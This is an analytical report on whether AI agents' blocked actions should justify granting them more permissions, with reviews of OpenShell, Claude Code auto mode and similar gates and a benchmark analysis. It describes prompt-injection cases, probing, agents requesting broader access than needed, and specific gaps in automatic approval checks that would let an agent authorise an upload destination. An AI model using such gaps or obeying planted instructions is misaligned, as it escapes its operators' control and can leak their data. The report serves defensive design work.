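# Should an AI agent's blocked attempts count as evidence that it needs more authority?

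## What a blocked attempt is, and the two ways to read it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) borrows Simon Willison's definition: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". These tools might include a command line, a file editor or a connection to a web service. Because the model picks its own steps, the people who run an agent can place a check between the choice and the action, and that check will refuse some of what the model tries. The system logs these blocked attempts. Some systems now use that log to draft new permissions, on the view that an agent's work probably requires whatever it keeps trying to do. That view may be right, but this practice may also grant authority simply because an agent tried repeatedly.

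### A refused documentation update

Suppose a team asks a coding agent to update a project's installation guide. The guide is in the project's repository (its stored files and their history) on GitHub, a service that hosts code. The agent reads the repository, finds that the guide includes a command that the latest release removed, corrects the guide in its own workspace, and tries to save the correction to GitHub. All the agent's traffic passes through a proxy, a program that inspects each outgoing request. The proxy's policy lets the agent read from GitHub but not write to it, so the proxy blocks the request before it reaches GitHub.

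NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*, a tutorial, walks through almost the same refusal, with a small script in place of the guide. Carried over to the documentation case and slightly shortened, its log entry would look like this:

```
action:    PUT
target:    /repos/acme/widget/contents/docs/install.md
decision:  deny
host:      api.github.com
policy:    github_rest_api
reason:    PUT /repos/acme/widget/contents/docs/install.md
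           not permitted by policy
```

PUT is the web's instruction to store something at a given address. The entry records the operation, its target, the verdict and the rule behind the verdict. It does not record that anyone asked for a documentation update, what the model had just read, what text it was trying to save, or whether it had another way to finish. The agent in the tutorial also carries a GitHub token, a credential with enough scope to make the change. The refusal concerns only whether the agent has permission to use that credential, not whether the credential works.

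An agent's *authority* is the set of actions it may carry out on given resources. In this case, it may only read the repository. The *gate* is the mechanism that allows or refuses each action. Here it is a fixed rule in a proxy; elsewhere it is a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) or a person who clicks "approve". A *denial*, or blocked attempt, is the gate's refusal of a single attempted action. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines a related concept, effective authority, as everything the agent can cause the surrounding system to do at a given moment, through any credential or tool it can reach. Effective authority exceeds permitted authority wherever the gate would let through an action the agent isn't permitted to take.

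After the denial, the agent could stop and tell the team that it cannot publish the guide, or it could look for another way. If it leaves the corrected file in the workspace for a person to upload, and the team accepts that, it has found a *compliant route*, a way to complete the task without any refused action. If it sends the same file through a channel that the proxy fails to inspect, it has used effective authority that nobody meant it to have.

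Alternatively, the agent could ask for the missing authority. Some gates return a *requestable denial*, a refusal indicating that the caller may apply for that authority. McGuinness (2026) drafts a standard format for these denials in *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile*. The request can also come from elsewhere in the system. In NVIDIA's OpenShell, the software behind the tutorial, a component can draft a new rule from accumulated denials and submit it to a developer, as NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* explains.

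A *capability proposal* is a drafted policy change that would permit something now refused. For the installation guide, it might allow PUT requests to the docs folder of this one repository. If someone with the right to do so approves it, the proposal becomes a *grant*, with a scope (which actions, on what) and a duration. A proposal can also begin with an *unmet intent*, which is something the agent said it wanted to do but had no permission or tool for, whether or not it tried. For example, an agent that reads the policy first, attempts nothing, and reports that it lacks write access has an unmet intent but no denial. A *denial-driven loop* is a design in which denials or unmet intents produce capability proposals.

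### Two readings of one line

The policy in the example is deliberately narrow. It follows the principle of *least privilege*. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage an accident or error can cause. They also wanted investigators to have fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege. They listed two related principles: complete mediation, which requires a check on every access to every object, and fail-safe defaults, under which the gate refuses anything that no rule permits.

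One way to read the log entry is that the agent had less authority than that principle calls for, because its job was to update a file in a repository and it wasn't allowed to write there. Whoever wrote the policy either wrote it before this task existed or misjudged what the task would need. Saltzer and Schroeder expected such mistakes, and used them to argue for listing what is permitted rather than what is prohibited. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to refuse something it should have allowed, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, possibly without anyone noticing. A gate that follows their advice will therefore deny some actions only because the policy has a mistake in it, and somebody ought to read those denials and fix the policy.

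On the other reading, the gate has stopped something it exists to stop. The agent, repository and file are the same, but this time, while gathering material, the agent opens a public comment thread where a stranger has written that the installation guide should tell users to download a script from an outside address. The agent mistakes the comment for an instruction and tries to save a guide that tells users to download the script. The log entry is identical in both cases because it records where the agent tried to write, but not what it tried to write.

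*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with the same structure. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a planted instruction to send the user's salary information to an external address. The gate blocks the assistant when it proposes to look up the salary, and again when it proposes to send an email outside the organisation. The gate does not have to detect that the instruction is hostile to get this right, because the user delegated reading a calendar and neither action is part of that.

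Someone who reads the log afterwards may have a harder time interpreting the attempt, and how hard depends on where the check is made. As Surapani and colleagues point out, a check at the email service would find a valid token and an outside recipient, which would also be true of a message the user had requested. Only a check with a record of which text prompted the action could distinguish the two. The proxy in the documentation case is in roughly the same position as that email service.

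The second reading can apply even without an attacker. A model can misjudge the scope of its task, or target the wrong repository because it got a name wrong. It can also engage in *probing*, which means making attempts that have the effect of finding or moving the limits of its authority, whether or not it intends to. A single log line is weak evidence for distinguishing any of these from legitimate work.

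Some denials fit neither reading. McGuinness distinguishes missing authority from missing information. Sometimes the gate would have allowed the action if the caller had passed along a fact it already had, in which case nobody needs to change the policy.

### Why refusals used to be rare

Least privilege means giving each job only the authority it needs, but organisations mostly granted authority by role. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains that it was impractical to set up a human employee's permissions afresh for every task. A role such as "technical writer" comes with more than enough permissions for a great many tasks, so its holder is seldom refused. Conventional software was seldom refused either, because its developers knew which operations it would perform and administrators could fix its permissions when they installed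 it.

In that world, McGuinness writes, refusals at run time were uncommon and typically indicated misconfiguration or attack, and the appropriate response was to log them, raise an alert or just refuse. Misconfiguration and attack are older forms of the two readings, and administrators have always had to tell them apart. But they had few cases to sort, and an unexpected refusal from a program with a fixed list of operations was unusual enough to be worth a person's time.

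Agents make this difficult because nobody lists their operations in advance. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant on GitHub. To summarize one repository's open issues, it needs only two read-only tools, confined to that repository. The next task is to repair a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after may involve a different repository. A common type of access token would cover all of these tasks, but it would give the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of them able to write, in every repository the user can reach. A token limited to what the first task needs would not be enough for the second. Even within one task, the authority an agent needs can change as new subgoals arise. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, allow for this in their file system design by letting the user adjust the rules while the agent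 works instead of asking for a complete policy at the start.

OpenID Foundation (2026), the standards body behind McGuinness's draft, contrasts agents with older applications, which followed predefined steps. When a step required extra approval, a person left the application, obtained it and came back. Agents pursue goals and discover tools as they go, so they "routinely" arrive at actions that policy cannot yet authorise. The foundation is promoting a standard for handling these refusals, which gives it a reason to stress how common they are, but its explanation seems sound. If the operator keeps authority tight and the model chooses the steps, the model will often choose steps it isn't authorised to take, and it will be denied when it attempts them.

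Current safety guidance also recommends tight authority. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that, under least privilege, an agent's scope should fit its current task and adjust as the task evolves, with explicit authorisation for any increase. It also recommends that developers build checks and rate limits that expose attempts to escalate privileges. Both recommendations are reasonable, and both apply to the refused write to the installation guide, which could be a reason to adjust the scope or an escalation attempt that someone should investigate.

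### Wanting, needing and being entitled

Both readings can be true at once. The team may be unable to publish its guide unless the agent writes to a public repository, while the company forbids agents from changing public repositories unless a person has reviewed the change. In that case, neither reading is the single correct one, because the log entry bears on three separate questions: whether the agent tried to make the change, whether the task needed it, and whether the agent should be allowed to make it.

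"Want" is shorthand for a modest fact, that the model's output proposed the action. A denial settles this almost by itself.

An agent's plan can require more authority than its task does. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, compare two plans for writing the same report. One drafts it locally from approved records, and the other sends those records to a hosted analysis service. An administrator who granted exactly what the second plan requires would still have granted too much, because the first plan produces the report without disclosing the records. So an agent can accurately report what its plan requires and still tell the administrator little about what the task requires. A *genuine need* exists when the agent cannot do the assigned task acceptably within its present authority. What counts as acceptable is open to argument. Having a person upload one corrected file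 by hand is a small nuisance, but having a person do it every night for forty repositories may defeat the purpose of using an agent.

Older security rules distinguish needing access from being entitled to it. The *Least Privilege* control from NIST, the US standards agency, allows only access that is both authorised and necessary for assigned tasks. Under NIST's definition of *need-to-know*, an authorised holder of official information decides whether someone requires it, not the person who wants to read it. Saltzer and Schroeder use the word "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before access, intended to allow human judgment about whether the access is needed.

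In practice, the answers can differ. During a release freeze, the agent may attempt a write that the task needs, and refusing it is still right. If the team would allow the write but a compliant route already works, the agent doesn't need the write, and least privilege is a reason to withhold it. A task can also need authority that the agent never tries to use, in which case the log stays empty and the guide stays wrong. A *false denial* occurs when the gate refuses an action that was within what the user or organisation wanted. Neither the agent's persistence nor the wording of the log entry is enough to establish one.

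A denial-driven loop takes what an agent tried to do and drafts a rule about what it should be allowed to do. Something has to establish that the agent needs the access before the rule takes effect, or the loop will change what the gate protects. Saltzer and Schroeder saw a version of this problem in systems where running programs could request changes to access. They wrote that to find out whether a user named O'Hara can read a certain file, one must check O'Hara's present access, whether O'Hara can change the rules for the file, and whether O'Hara can change who may change them. An agent whose blocked attempts reliably lead to grants has something close to the power to change the rules, even if its present permissions look modest.

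The question is whether blocked attempts should count as evidence that an agent needs more authority, and if so, how heavily and after what further checks. The report starts with existing systems because they differ in what they collect and in who approves the result. It then covers the evidence on how much one denial reveals about need, when a run of denials is a warning, what agents do after a refusal, and whether granting authority afterwards rewards probing. The procedures for testing whether a need is real, deciding the request, and checking and withdrawing granted authority depend on those answers, so they follow the evidence.

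## Systems that turn denials into permission proposals

A person or program that turns one refused action into a rule about future actions has to decide how far to generalise, for example from one file to a folder, or from one request to everything on a server. Existing designs, the oldest of which does not involve AI, differ in who makes that choice, how much that person or program can find out about the task, and how long the rule lasts.

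### Rules written straight from the log

SELinux is a security system for Linux that attaches a label, called a type, to every process and every file. Unless a rule lets one type act on the other, the kernel refuses the access and logs the refusal. A command-line tool called audit2allow reads those log entries and writes the rules that would have let the accesses through. Suppose a web server tries to write to a file in somebody's home directory. In simplified form, the log entry and the resulting rule look like this:

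```
denied { write }   file name:     install.md
                   process type:  httpd_t
                   file type:     user_home_t

allow httpd_t user_home_t:file write;
```

The proposed rule doesn't name the file, because SELinux rules refer to types. A denial on one file therefore produces a rule about every file of that type, which here includes most of what users keep in their home directories. An administrator then decides whether to install the rule. If installed, it remains in force across reboots until someone removes it.

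Red Hat, whose Linux distribution ships with SELinux enabled, tells administrators not to use audit2allow as their first response to a denial. They should first check for a wrong label. For instance, a file moved from a home directory to the web server's directory keeps its old type and needs relabeling. The next most common cause is a changed configuration, such as a service moved to an unusual port, which the administrator can declare to SELinux without writing a new rule. If a rule is missing, Red Hat says the usual cause is a bug in the policy it ships, and asks administrators to report it. The tool's manual also warns that its suggestions can be broad and advises against applying them blindly.

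The web server does need the mislabelled file, so this is a false denial and somebody ought to fix it. But the rule that audit2allow drafts would open every home directory on the machine to the web server. Even when a need is genuine, the drafted rule may be the wrong way to meet it.

Cloud providers have built similar tools. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers IAM Access Analyzer, which drafts a policy from the logged activity of a user or program. In late 2025, AWS released IAM Policy Autopilot, which mainly drafts policies from an application's code. Autopilot can also take an access-denied error and propose the missing permission for a developer to approve. A coding assistant can call Autopilot as a tool, so the assistant that ran into the error can also start fixing it.

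AWS's error messages commonly distinguish an action that no policy allows from one that a policy explicitly forbids. If no policy allows the action, perhaps nobody thought about it. An explicit prohibition means that somebody wrote a rule against the action, and adding a permission would have no effect because prohibitions override permissions in AWS. A system that records only "denied" can't tell these two cases apart when it proposes new permissions.

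### An agent that drafts its own rule

OpenShell, the NVIDIA software from the documentation example, runs each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with separate rules for files, processes and network traffic. OpenShell's policy advisor proposes changes only to the network rules. OpenShell sets the file and process rules when the sandbox starts, and changing them requires creating a new sandbox. An agent that repeatedly fails to open a forbidden directory will therefore never trigger a proposal to allow access to it.

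The advisor is off until an operator enables it. With it on, the agent would send its PUT request to update the installation guide, and the proxy would answer with status 403 ("forbidden") and a structured description of the refusal. The description would list the host and port, the program that made the request, the method, the path and the missing rule. The answer would also include instructions for applying for access, which makes this a requestable denial. The agent could then read an instruction file inside the sandbox and query a local service for the current policy and its recent denials.

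Next the agent drafts a rule and submits it to the same local service. Adapted from the example in NVIDIA's developer guide, the proposal might contain:

```
summary:   Allow gh to update documentation in acme/widget
program:   /usr/bin/gh
host:      api.github.com, port 443
allow:     PUT /repos/acme/widget/contents/docs/**
```

The two asterisks match anything below the docs folder. The agent needed to change one file but asked for permission to change all of them. This is probably sensible for documentation, but it is still a generalisation, and this time the agent made it. NVIDIA tells reviewers that they are approving the structured rule and that the agent's explanation is only supporting context. This is the right guidance because the proxy enforces only the rule. An agent could accurately describe a documentation fix while proposing a rule that covers the whole repository.

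The proposal goes to the gateway, a control program outside the sandbox, which holds it as pending. A developer approves or rejects it from outside the sandbox, so the agent cannot approve its own proposal. The agent keeps a single web request open while it waits for the answer. If the developer approves, OpenShell loads the new rule into the running sandbox, confirms that the local policy covers it, and tells the agent, which may then retry the original action once. If the developer rejects the proposal, the agent receives the reason, for example that the rule should cover only the docs folder, and can submit a narrower version or stop.

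OpenShell can also generate a proposal without a request from the agent. A component that NVIDIA calls the mechanistic mapper collects denials and groups them by host, port and program. If the proxy has data on individual requests, the mapper can draft a rule with methods and paths. Otherwise it drafts a rule for the whole connection, and the proxy passes traffic under that rule without inspecting the contents. So the mapper proposes its broadest rules when OpenShell has the least information about what the agent was doing.

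On both paths, a proposal can add rules but not remove them. If a proposed hostname resolves to an internal or private address, OpenShell keeps blocking the connection until a developer explicitly lists that address.

NVIDIA's *What's the best way to require human approval before an AI agent* (2026) describes NemoClaw, a product that uses OpenShell and shows each blocked connection to an operator, who approves or denies it. An approval lasts through restarts, until someone destroys the sandbox and creates a new one. It remains in force after the agent finishes the task, so if the agent has a different job in the same sandbox a month later, it can still write to the docs folder.

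The number of denials in such a system depends partly on the starting policy its designers choose. For example, *feat(policy): add agentic approval loop* (2026), a change to OpenShell's code proposed by the developer zredlined, reduced the standard GitHub settings from read and write access to read access only, so that agents would obtain write access through the approval loop. This applies the principle of least privilege, but it also means that an agent doing ordinary work on GitHub will encounter denials by design. Denial counts from before and after the change would not be comparable.

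### Approval without a reviewer

An earlier version of NVIDIA's guide stated that the policy advisor never grants access automatically. The change zredlined drafted in May 2026 added an automatic mode, which the current guide documents. Manual approval remains the default. An operator can turn on automatic mode for one sandbox or all of them, or require manual approval for all of them so that nobody can switch an individual sandbox to automatic mode.

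In either mode, OpenShell runs each proposal through what NVIDIA calls a policy prover, which compares the current policy with the policy as it would be after the change. The underlying technique, which Watson (2026) introduces in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, translates policies into logical formulas and uses a solver to work out what follows from them. A solver can cover every request that a rule could match, whereas ordinary testing covers only the requests someone thought to try.

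The prover looks for four things, and any one of them sends the proposal to a person:

- The rule reaches an address that cloud machines use to fetch information about themselves. Such addresses can hand out credentials, so the prover flags them in every case.
- A program whose traffic the proxy cannot inspect, such as ssh, gains access to a host for which the sandbox has a credential.
- A program gains access, with a credential, to a host and port it could not previously reach that way.
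- A program that could already reach a host with a credential gains a new method there, such as PUT where it previously had only GET.

If the prover finds none of these, the gateway in automatic mode approves the rule at once and logs that no person was involved. It would not automatically approve the write to the installation guide. The fourth check applies because the agent already reads from GitHub with a token and PUT is a new method.

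The demonstration published by zredlined shows both outcomes. The agent first asked to download a public description of GitHub's API from a host where it had no credential, and the policy reloaded about 0.7 seconds after the proposal. It then tried to write a file to a repository. The proxy refused, the agent proposed a rule, the prover reported new access with a credential, and the request waited for review. A script approved it in place of a person, and the retry succeeded about 14 seconds after the refusal.

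NVIDIA calls a proposal with no findings "provably safe under the model", but the four checks don't cover the data that an agent might send. Three concern credentials, and the fourth concerns addresses that give credentials out. Suppose the planted comment from the documentation example persuades the agent to propose a rule allowing POST requests to a stranger's server. The server has an ordinary public address, the proxy can inspect the traffic, and the sandbox has no credential for it. As NVIDIA describes the checks, the gateway would approve this rule automatically, and the agent could then upload the team's source code. NVIDIA's overview lists uploads of source code to unauthorised destinations among the threats that network policy is meant to prevent, but in automatic mode an agent can get a destination authorised by proposing it.

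The checks seem to leave a similar gap on hosts where the agent does have a credential. As documented, the fourth check reacts to a new method but not to a new path. Once a developer has approved PUT requests to the docs folder, a later proposal to allow PUT requests to the folder that holds the release scripts adds no new host or method, so the checks, read literally, would let it through. An earlier version of the prover tried to judge how narrow a rule was, but zredlined removed that part because it gave inconsistent results for equivalent ways of writing a rule.

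Automatic mode also applies to the mechanistic mapper. When an agent tries to reach an unlisted host, OpenShell turns the resulting denials into a rule without anyone having to draft it. If the prover finds no credential involved, the gateway approves the rule. The agent gains authority without requesting it or giving a reason. Among current products, this is the clearest case of a blocked attempt being sufficient grounds for granting authority.

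After a rejection, the agent also learns which of the four checks its proposal triggered. NVIDIA intends this to help the agent write a narrower rule, which is useful if the agent is honest. But the same information would help an agent find a rule that triggers none of the checks, and that rule might not be safer.

OpenShell's developers are still changing this part of the system. The May draft postponed several additions, including review by a language model and a way for the prover to distinguish read-only tokens from those that can write. In November, *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) announced a move to Cedar, an existing language for writing access policies. One reason was "decidable policy comparison", meaning a program can always determine whether one policy permits something that another does not. That should make the prover's answers more dependable, but it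 won't determine which differences matter, and the gap over uploaded data is a problem of that kind.

### Trust settings drafted after several blocks

When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs in *auto mode*, a second model acts as a classifier and reviews actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions in recent versions, so many users will have it without having chosen it. The classifier blocks actions that look destructive or irreversible, or that reach outside the user's own environment, which at first consists of the working directory and the repository's configured remote copies. An agent that tries to push to another of the company's repositories will probably be blocked, even if everyone at the company would consider that routine.

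According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, Claude Code keeps a list of recently denied actions. The user can mark one for retry, and Claude Code then sends the model a message that it may repeat that call. The user's approval applies to that one action and doesn't change the written policy.

A user who looks only at the list is deciding based on the agent's account of its own action, which OpenShell's reviewers are told to treat as secondary. For a blocked shell command, the list shows the description Claude wrote, while the command itself is in the transcript. In most sessions, the stated reason is just the fixed phrase "Blocked by classifier".

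When an agent needs a destination throughout its work, Anthropic recommends adding it to a list that describes the user's trusted environment. The entries are ordinary prose, which the classifier reads as context when it judges later actions. One of Anthropic's example entries covers a company's whole account on a code-hosting server "and all repos under it". This is convenient and may be correct for a company that wants its agents to work anywhere in its own code. But if a user adds such an entry in response to one refused push to one repository, it permits far more than the agent tried to do.

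Claude Code can also draft these entries. If auto mode has blocked several actions and the user has no entries yet, Claude Code waits until the agent has finished responding and then offers to draft some. If the user agrees, it reads the project's instructions, configuration files and remote repositories, as well as the user's existing permission settings. It also reads the hosts, storage buckets and command names from commands that Claude ran in recent sessions on the project. It does not read the user's messages for this purpose. With permission, it also scans the first word of each command in the user's shell history and the names of other repositories on the machine.

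Blocked attempts determine when the offer appears, but most of its content comes from other sources, such as the repository's configuration. This is better than copying denials into rules, because the configuration is evidence about the project that doesn't depend on what the agent tried. The separation is incomplete because the draft also includes hosts from the agent's own commands. If the agent has been contacting a server it doesn't need, those commands become a reason to list the server as trusted.

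The user accepts or discards the draft as a whole and can edit single entries only after saving. Claude Code saves the draft in the user's personal settings, where its entries apply to every project on the machine until the user changes them, even though the evidence came from one project. After saving, Claude Code also offers to delete old permission rules that would approve destructive commands without review.

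Accepting a draft can also weaken an organisation's rules. Auto mode distinguishes hard prohibitions, which nothing overrides, from soft ones, which an exception can lift. A developer cannot delete a soft prohibition the organisation has set but can write an exception to it, and the setup command sometimes drafts exceptions along with the trust entries. So a developer tired of interruptions may accept a draft that lifts a restriction the organisation set on purpose. Anthropic acknowledges that these combined settings are not a firm boundary and directs organisations to the separate deny rules, which Claude Code applies before the classifier runs.

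Anthropic has closed one way an agent might have changed the rules without asking anyone. The classifier ignores auto mode settings stored in a project's directory, because a repository or build step could otherwise supply its own permissions. Older versions read one such file, and since an agent can usually write to the project it is working on, being able to edit files came close to being able to edit its own policy. Saltzer and Schroeder's point about who can change the rules applies here.

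According to Anthropic's guidance, repeated denials for the same destination "usually mean the classifier is missing context". This is plausible for a classifier that starts by trusting almost nothing outside the working repository. It is much less plausible once the user has described the environment in detail, because a new run of blocks then has fewer innocent explanations.

### Approving one action at a time

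Some systems respond to a denial by reconsidering the same action without changing the policy. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes how its AI code editor does this. The agent's shell commands run in a sandbox where possible. If a command fails because of a sandbox restriction, the agent can retry it outside the sandbox, subject to a classifier's review. If the classifier approves, that command runs with much wider access, but the next one starts in the sandbox again.

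When OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, asks to cross its sandbox boundary, another agent can review the request. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer receives the exact request and a condensed transcript that typically includes the user's messages, the relevant tool calls and the tools' output. It doesn't receive Codex's private reasoning. Claude Code's classifier, by contrast, reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the commands' output.

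The difference matters for the planted comment in the documentation example. Codex's reviewer could read the comment and identify it as a stranger's instruction, but the comment could also mislead the reviewer. Claude Code's classifier would never receive the comment, so it would have to detect that nothing the user wrote called for a download from an outside address. The same kind of reasoning protects the calendar assistant in Surapani and colleagues' example.

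AC4A, an access-control system for agents, has configurable responses to a refusal, ranging from asking the user about the missing permission to granting it automatically. In the automatic mode, the agent gains authority by trying to use it, and the system only keeps a record. Such a record can be useful for developing a policy. SELinux, for example, has a permissive mode that allows everything and logs what it would have refused. Administrators use it to work out a first policy for new software, but they are studying the program before they rely on the restrictions. When an agent can reach real credentials and data, granting permissions automatically removes the protection, even though the system still appears to control access.

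### Evidence other than the refusal

An Internet-Draft on intent declaration describes a system in which an agent declares what it means to do, so it can register an unmet intent without first being blocked. Internet-Drafts are working documents that anyone may submit to the body that sets internet standards, and they have no official standing. The system can also take earlier failures into account when it applies policy, and these could count for or against giving the agent more authority. An operator could offer a narrow permission after three failed attempts, or could require a person's approval for everything the agent does afterwards. In audit2allow and OpenShell's mapper, failures can only count towards more authority, because those tools can only draft permissions.

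AgentWarden uses logs for nearly the opposite purpose, to learn the smallest set of tools that a type of task requires. It analyzes logs by type of task rather than by refused action. Suppose agents update installation guides fifty times. In forty-eight runs they leave the corrected file for a person to upload, and in two they repeatedly try to write to GitHub. A denial-driven loop would propose write access. A system looking for the smallest sufficient set has a reason to leave it out, because the forty-eight runs show that agents can do the task without it.

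A policy drafted from logs of successful work, as AWS's Access Analyzer does, will omit any action the gate has always refused and repeat the old policy's mistakes. Only the denials then show what is missing. Logs of successful work tend to understate what agents need and logs of denials tend to overstate it, so a designer who has both should compare them for the same type of task.

### Where an attempt is enough

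In most of these designs, a person, a model or a fixed set of checks decides whether a blocked attempt leads to a new permission. How well people make that decision is a question about the procedure for deciding requests. The table separates what an attempt can do without a decision from what happens after approval.

| Design | Who or what approves | How long the grant lasts | What an attempt alone can do |
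| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| audit2allow | Administrator | Until someone removes the rule | Supply the text of a rule |
| IAM Policy Autopilot | Developer | Until someone changes the policy | Supply the error from which the tool drafts a permission |
| OpenShell, manual mode | Developer | Until someone destroys the sandbox | Produce a pending proposal, even if the agent never asks |
| OpenShell, automatic mode | Four fixed checks, then a developer if any check finds something | Until someone destroys the sandbox | Obtain access to a new host where no credential applies |
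| Claude Code, retry | User | One call | Add an entry to the list of denials |
| Claude Code, setup | User, who accepts or discards the whole draft | Until the user changes the settings | Help trigger the offer to draft trust settings |
| Cursor | Classifier | One command | Obtain a review for running outside the sandbox |
| AC4A, automatic granting | Nobody | Depends on the permission granted | Obtain the missing permission |

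## How much one denial says about need

Some blocked attempts come from tasks that an agent cannot finish within its present authority. Others have different causes, most of which call for something other than granting a permission. OpenShell's automatic mode and AC4A can grant a permission after a single blocked attempt, which would be a sensible shortcut if most blocked attempts were of the first kind.

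### What causes a denial

The table lists six causes, with the refused write to the installation guide as the example.

| Cause | How it might happen with the guide | What it would justify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No compliant route exists | The team needs the guide published overnight, when nobody is there to upload it | Considering a grant, if agents should be publishing the guide at all |
| The agent missed a compliant route | The team would have accepted a corrected file in the workspace | Telling the agent about that route |
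| A retry of the same action | The agent, or its GitHub client, resends the refused request | Nothing beyond what the original denial justified |
| False denial | The team meant to allow writes to the docs folder, but the rule misspells the repository's name | Correcting the rule, or letting this one write through |
| Planted instructions | The agent obeys the stranger's comment | Keeping the refusal and checking what else the agent did after reading the comment |
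| Probing | The agent tries one repository after another until a write succeeds | Keeping the refusal and reviewing the session |

These causes can overlap. The misspelled rule produces a false denial, and it may also leave the agent with no permitted way to do the task until somebody corrects the rule.

An agent can overlook a permitted way to do a task because it tries to get more access than the task requires. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case where someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier blocked it. The task did require a new role, but a proposal copied from the denied request would have included full administrative control instead of read-only billing access.

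Vague instructions can have a similar effect. In one incident from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on operations tasks whose instructions were harmless but left details such as the target unclear. The agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent and model. A gate that refuses guesses like these is working correctly, and the remedy is to ask the user which job they meant.

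A denial can result from a fault in the gate. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reviews eleven denials on harmless tasks case by case. Five occurred only because the researchers' model of the sandbox treated read-only commands as writes. The other six reflected real limits, but the review traced them to two layers of the system that differed on which folders were writable. *AGATE* (2026) tests a defence that tracks where an agent's data came from, and reports eight denials during ordinary file processing. Only one correctly matched the rule it was meant to enforce. Five came from legitimate reuse of a file's content and two from matching on file names alone. These samples are tiny, but most of the denials in each suggested that the gate needed repair.

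Users may be unable to tell that this has happened. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), which analyses public incident reports, describes people who had given Codex's desktop app full access and told it never to ask for approval. The app still rejected file deletions they had clearly authorised, and the only explanation it gave was "blocked by policy". One of them decompiled the app and found that it was following a saved setting for that machine instead of the global setting on the screen. Those users had already granted the permission, so granting it again in the same menu would have changed nothing.

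Even a clear false denial does not show that the agent needed the call. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores refusals of calls a task requires separately from refusals of calls the agent is entitled to make but does not need. For example, an agent correcting one command in the installation guide is entitled to read the project's style page first, but can make the correction without it.

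### An experiment with known answers

To measure how much a denial reveals about need, researchers have to know, independently of the agent's behaviour, whether each task was possible within the policy. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) worked this out for 89 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark. Their software, Boundary-Bench, runs the tasks under increasingly strict security policies.

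The study tested 12 agents, each a model combined with the program that runs it, such as GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. Every agent tried every task three times at each of three policy levels. The open level gave the agent administrator rights, unrestricted network access and a writable file system. The middle level removed administrator rights. The strictest level also limited the network to 205 domains that developers commonly use, and made everything read-only except the workspace and a few temporary and cache folders. The operating system enforced these limits and nobody told the agents about them, so an agent learned of a limit only when it got an error.

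Before interpreting the results, the researchers replayed each task's reference solution, the worked answer that comes with the benchmark, under the strictest policy. It worked unchanged for 50 tasks. For the others, they tried to write a new solution that stayed within the policy, and succeeded for 32. For example, the reference solution to one statistics task downloads a package from a site outside the permitted list, so the researchers fetched the same package from a copy on GitHub and built it in the workspace.

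The remaining seven tasks have no compliant solution. Six require the agent to write to a read-only system folder, for instance by installing a program at a fixed location. The seventh requires a file available only from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets and is not on the list.

The audit also showed how a faulty check can lead to the wrong classification. On five tasks, the benchmark's automatic check rejected valid work because it looked for the result in the wrong place. One of these tasks asked for a build of the database program SQLite. Agents built it in the workspace, as instructed, but the original check failed every one of them. With a corrected check, 80.6% passed. Without the correction, the task would have seemed to require write access to a system folder.

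The Hugging Face task had the opposite problem. In 13 trials, agents passed by submitting the expected number even though the policy blocked the data they needed to compute it. They may have memorised the answer. Anyone who looked only at the pass rate would have concluded that the task could be done within the policy.

Under the strictest policy, denials became more common as the permitted routes narrowed:

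| Tasks | Number | Trials with at least one denial | Average denials per trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaffected: the reference solution still works | 50 | 14.4% | 0.95 |
| Affected: solvable by another route | 32 | 51.6% | 3.81 |
| No compliant solution | 7 | 67.8% | 10.18 |

### What one denial adds

Suppose someone knows only that a trial contained at least one denial and wants to know how likely it is that the task had no compliant solution. Before looking at the log, the answer is 7 in 89, or 7.9%. To update it, imagine that an agent tries each of the 89 tasks once, and use the rates above to work out how many trials with a denial to expect from each group:

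```
no compliant solution        7 × 0.678  =   4.75
affected                    32 × 0.516  =  16.51
unaffected                  50 × 0.144  =   7.20

-----
all trials with a denial                   28.46

4.75 / 28.46  =  16.7%
```

The same result follows from the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another. The probability of a denial is 0.678 if the task has no compliant solution and averages 0.289 across the 82 solvable tasks ((16.51 + 7.20) / 82), so the ratio is about 2.3. Multiplying the starting odds of 7 to 82 by 2.3 gives odds of about 1 to 5, or a probability of 16.7%.

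A denial roughly doubles the chance that the task needs more authority, but in five out of six trials with a denial, the agent could have done the task without more authority. More than half of the trials with a denial (58%) come from the 32 tasks that have another route. A denial would still be weak evidence if every trial of the seven impossible tasks produced one. The chance that a task with a denial needs more authority would rise only to about 23%, because the solvable tasks are far more numerous and often produce denials too.

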